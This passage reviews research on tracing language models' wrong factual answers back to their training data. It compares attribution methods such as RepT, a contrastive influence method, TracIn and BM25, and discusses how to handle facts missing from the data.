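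Studies of fact tracing usually attribute correct answers. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced the task of tracing a model's factual statements to training examples. In its benchmark FTRACE-TREX, as Park and colleagues describe it, a method should find the abstracts from which the model learned a new fact during fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents in this benchmark and retrained the model, which reduced its factual accuracy by up to 46%. This is good evidence that attribution can find the training data that supports facts a model has learned, but it can't show what attribution would find for a right answer the model failed to give.

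### Evidence from wrong answers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the wrong output itself in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They fine-tuned three language models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 with a planted error, such as answers that gave the symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag. The models repeated the planted errors in 78% to 87% of test questions. Of the 100 training examples that their method, RepT, ranked highest for these errors, 88% to 98% were planted, compared with 34% to 53% for the best competing method in each case.

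These results are less informative about the choice of target than they seem. All the planted examples in the silver test were about silver, while the ordinary examples were randomly selected instructions. A search for training examples about silver would probably have found most of the planted ones, even without using the answer, Na or Ag. A harder test would include as many correct examples about silver as planted ones.

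Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto provide the most direct evidence that the wrong answer alone can be a poor target for attribution. They altered names in the training summaries of some news articles, for example replacing London with Belfast in 1,234 of them, and trained a model that made the same mistake. They then corrected the name in five of the model's wrong summaries.

Their method trains one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another on the wrong ones. A training example gets a high score if its loss is higher in the copy trained on the corrected summaries than in the other copy, so the scores estimate how much each example influences the gap between the two outputs. They then train a classifier to separate the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest.

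Each ranking was scored on how well it separated altered from unaltered summaries, with 100 being perfect. The full method scored 96.4 for the London–Belfast errors, but only 17.7 without the comparison to the corrected summaries. TracIn, used to trace the wrong summaries, scored 2.1. Adding the comparison and the classifier raised its score to 86.8. The comparison probably helps because the wrong and corrected summaries differ by only one name, so comparing them cancels the influence of their shared topic and style.

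The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. Of the summaries produced by a model trained on *New York Times* summaries, 18.1% named people who did not appear in the article. Removing 50,000 training examples and retraining reduced this to 5.2% when Ladhak and colleagues chose the examples with their method, but only to 17.9% when they used TracIn. They did not test the corrected summaries alone as a target, so the results favour comparing the two answers but do not show which answer is the better target by itself.

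*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of wrong answers to factual questions. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 365 million web passages and asked it to complete 5,415 factual statements. In their main results, they attributed the reference answer for every statement, even where the model was wrong. For 51.5% of the facts, the ten strongest proponents included a passage that supported the fact. BM25, a standard keyword-search method, found such a passage for 84.5%.

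The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most increase the model's chance of giving it. When Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on a single proponent, the probability of the reference answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 points for passages from BM25. These averages include both questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong.

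For the 1,592 questions on which the model's answer was marked wrong, Chang and colleagues also attributed that answer. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the ten strongest proponents supported it. Many of these answers were in fact correct, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that the training data contained many false statements. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the reference answer was "comedian", though he is both. It also placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the reference answer was "Australia", though both countries have a Victoria Park.

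Only 7.1% of the proponents for these answers supported them. That figure may be too low, because a manual check found that the automatic classifier wrongly rejected 11% of the passages it marked as unsupportive. A much larger share of the proponents matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was often guessing. Chang and colleagues do not give a matching breakdown of the reference answers' proponents for the same 1,592 questions, so their results can't show whether those proponents would have explained the errors better than the proponents for the model's own answers.

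*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) compares a correct and an incorrect answer from a model that answers questions about images. The most influential training examples for the wrong answer emphasised visual features associated with that answer. This fits the idea that attributing the answer the model gave shows what misled it, but the comparison covers only one error.

### When the right fact is missing

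Now suppose that no training document names Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. Only the last two documents in the table remain, and their exact scores would change because the model would have learned different probabilities. The strongest proponent of "Sydney" is the document about New South Wales, which suggests that the model confused a state's capital with the country's. The strongest proponent of "Canberra" is the list of other countries' capitals, which contains nothing about Australia.

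One error that Chang and colleagues traced may have come from a default guess. The model gave the language of "Présent" as English instead of French, and a high-ranking proponent was a web page that repeatedly stated that an entry was "only available in English". The page contains nothing about "Présent", but it may have helped make "English" a default answer. Chang and colleagues also suspect that repetitive pages can rank highly because the gradients of many loosely relevant sentences add up. Retraining without such pages would show whether they caused the error.

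Loosely related proponents are not a reliable sign of an error, because a guess can be right. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the strongest proponent was a passage about a different man named Alemayehu. Comparing the proponents of wrong answers with those of correct answers about equally obscure facts would therefore be useful.

Attribution scores can't show that a fact is missing from the training data, because some examples will rank highest even if none of them states the fact. A keyword search for the question and the reference answer is a better check, as the results for BM25 suggest. If the search finds the fact, the model may have seen it too rarely or learned a competing association more strongly. If the search finds nothing, the fact is probably missing, though the search could have missed an unusual wording.

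If the fact is missing from the training data, deleting the examples that led the model to the wrong answer may only change the guess, for example from Sydney to Melbourne. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the training data is faulty, and that removing examples may not help when a model has learned a misleading pattern from sound data.

The remedy is to add documents that state the fact, but the existing proponents of the right answer may be a poor guide to choosing them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes more generally that the most influential examples from a model's past need not be the best ones to show it next. The list of other capitals is a proponent of "Canberra", but more lists like it would make "Sydney" more likely too. A developer can test a new document by training a copy of the model on it for one step and measuring how the probabilities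 of both answers change. The document is more likely to correct the error if the probability of "Canberra" rises relative to that of "Sydney" than if both answers just become more probable.
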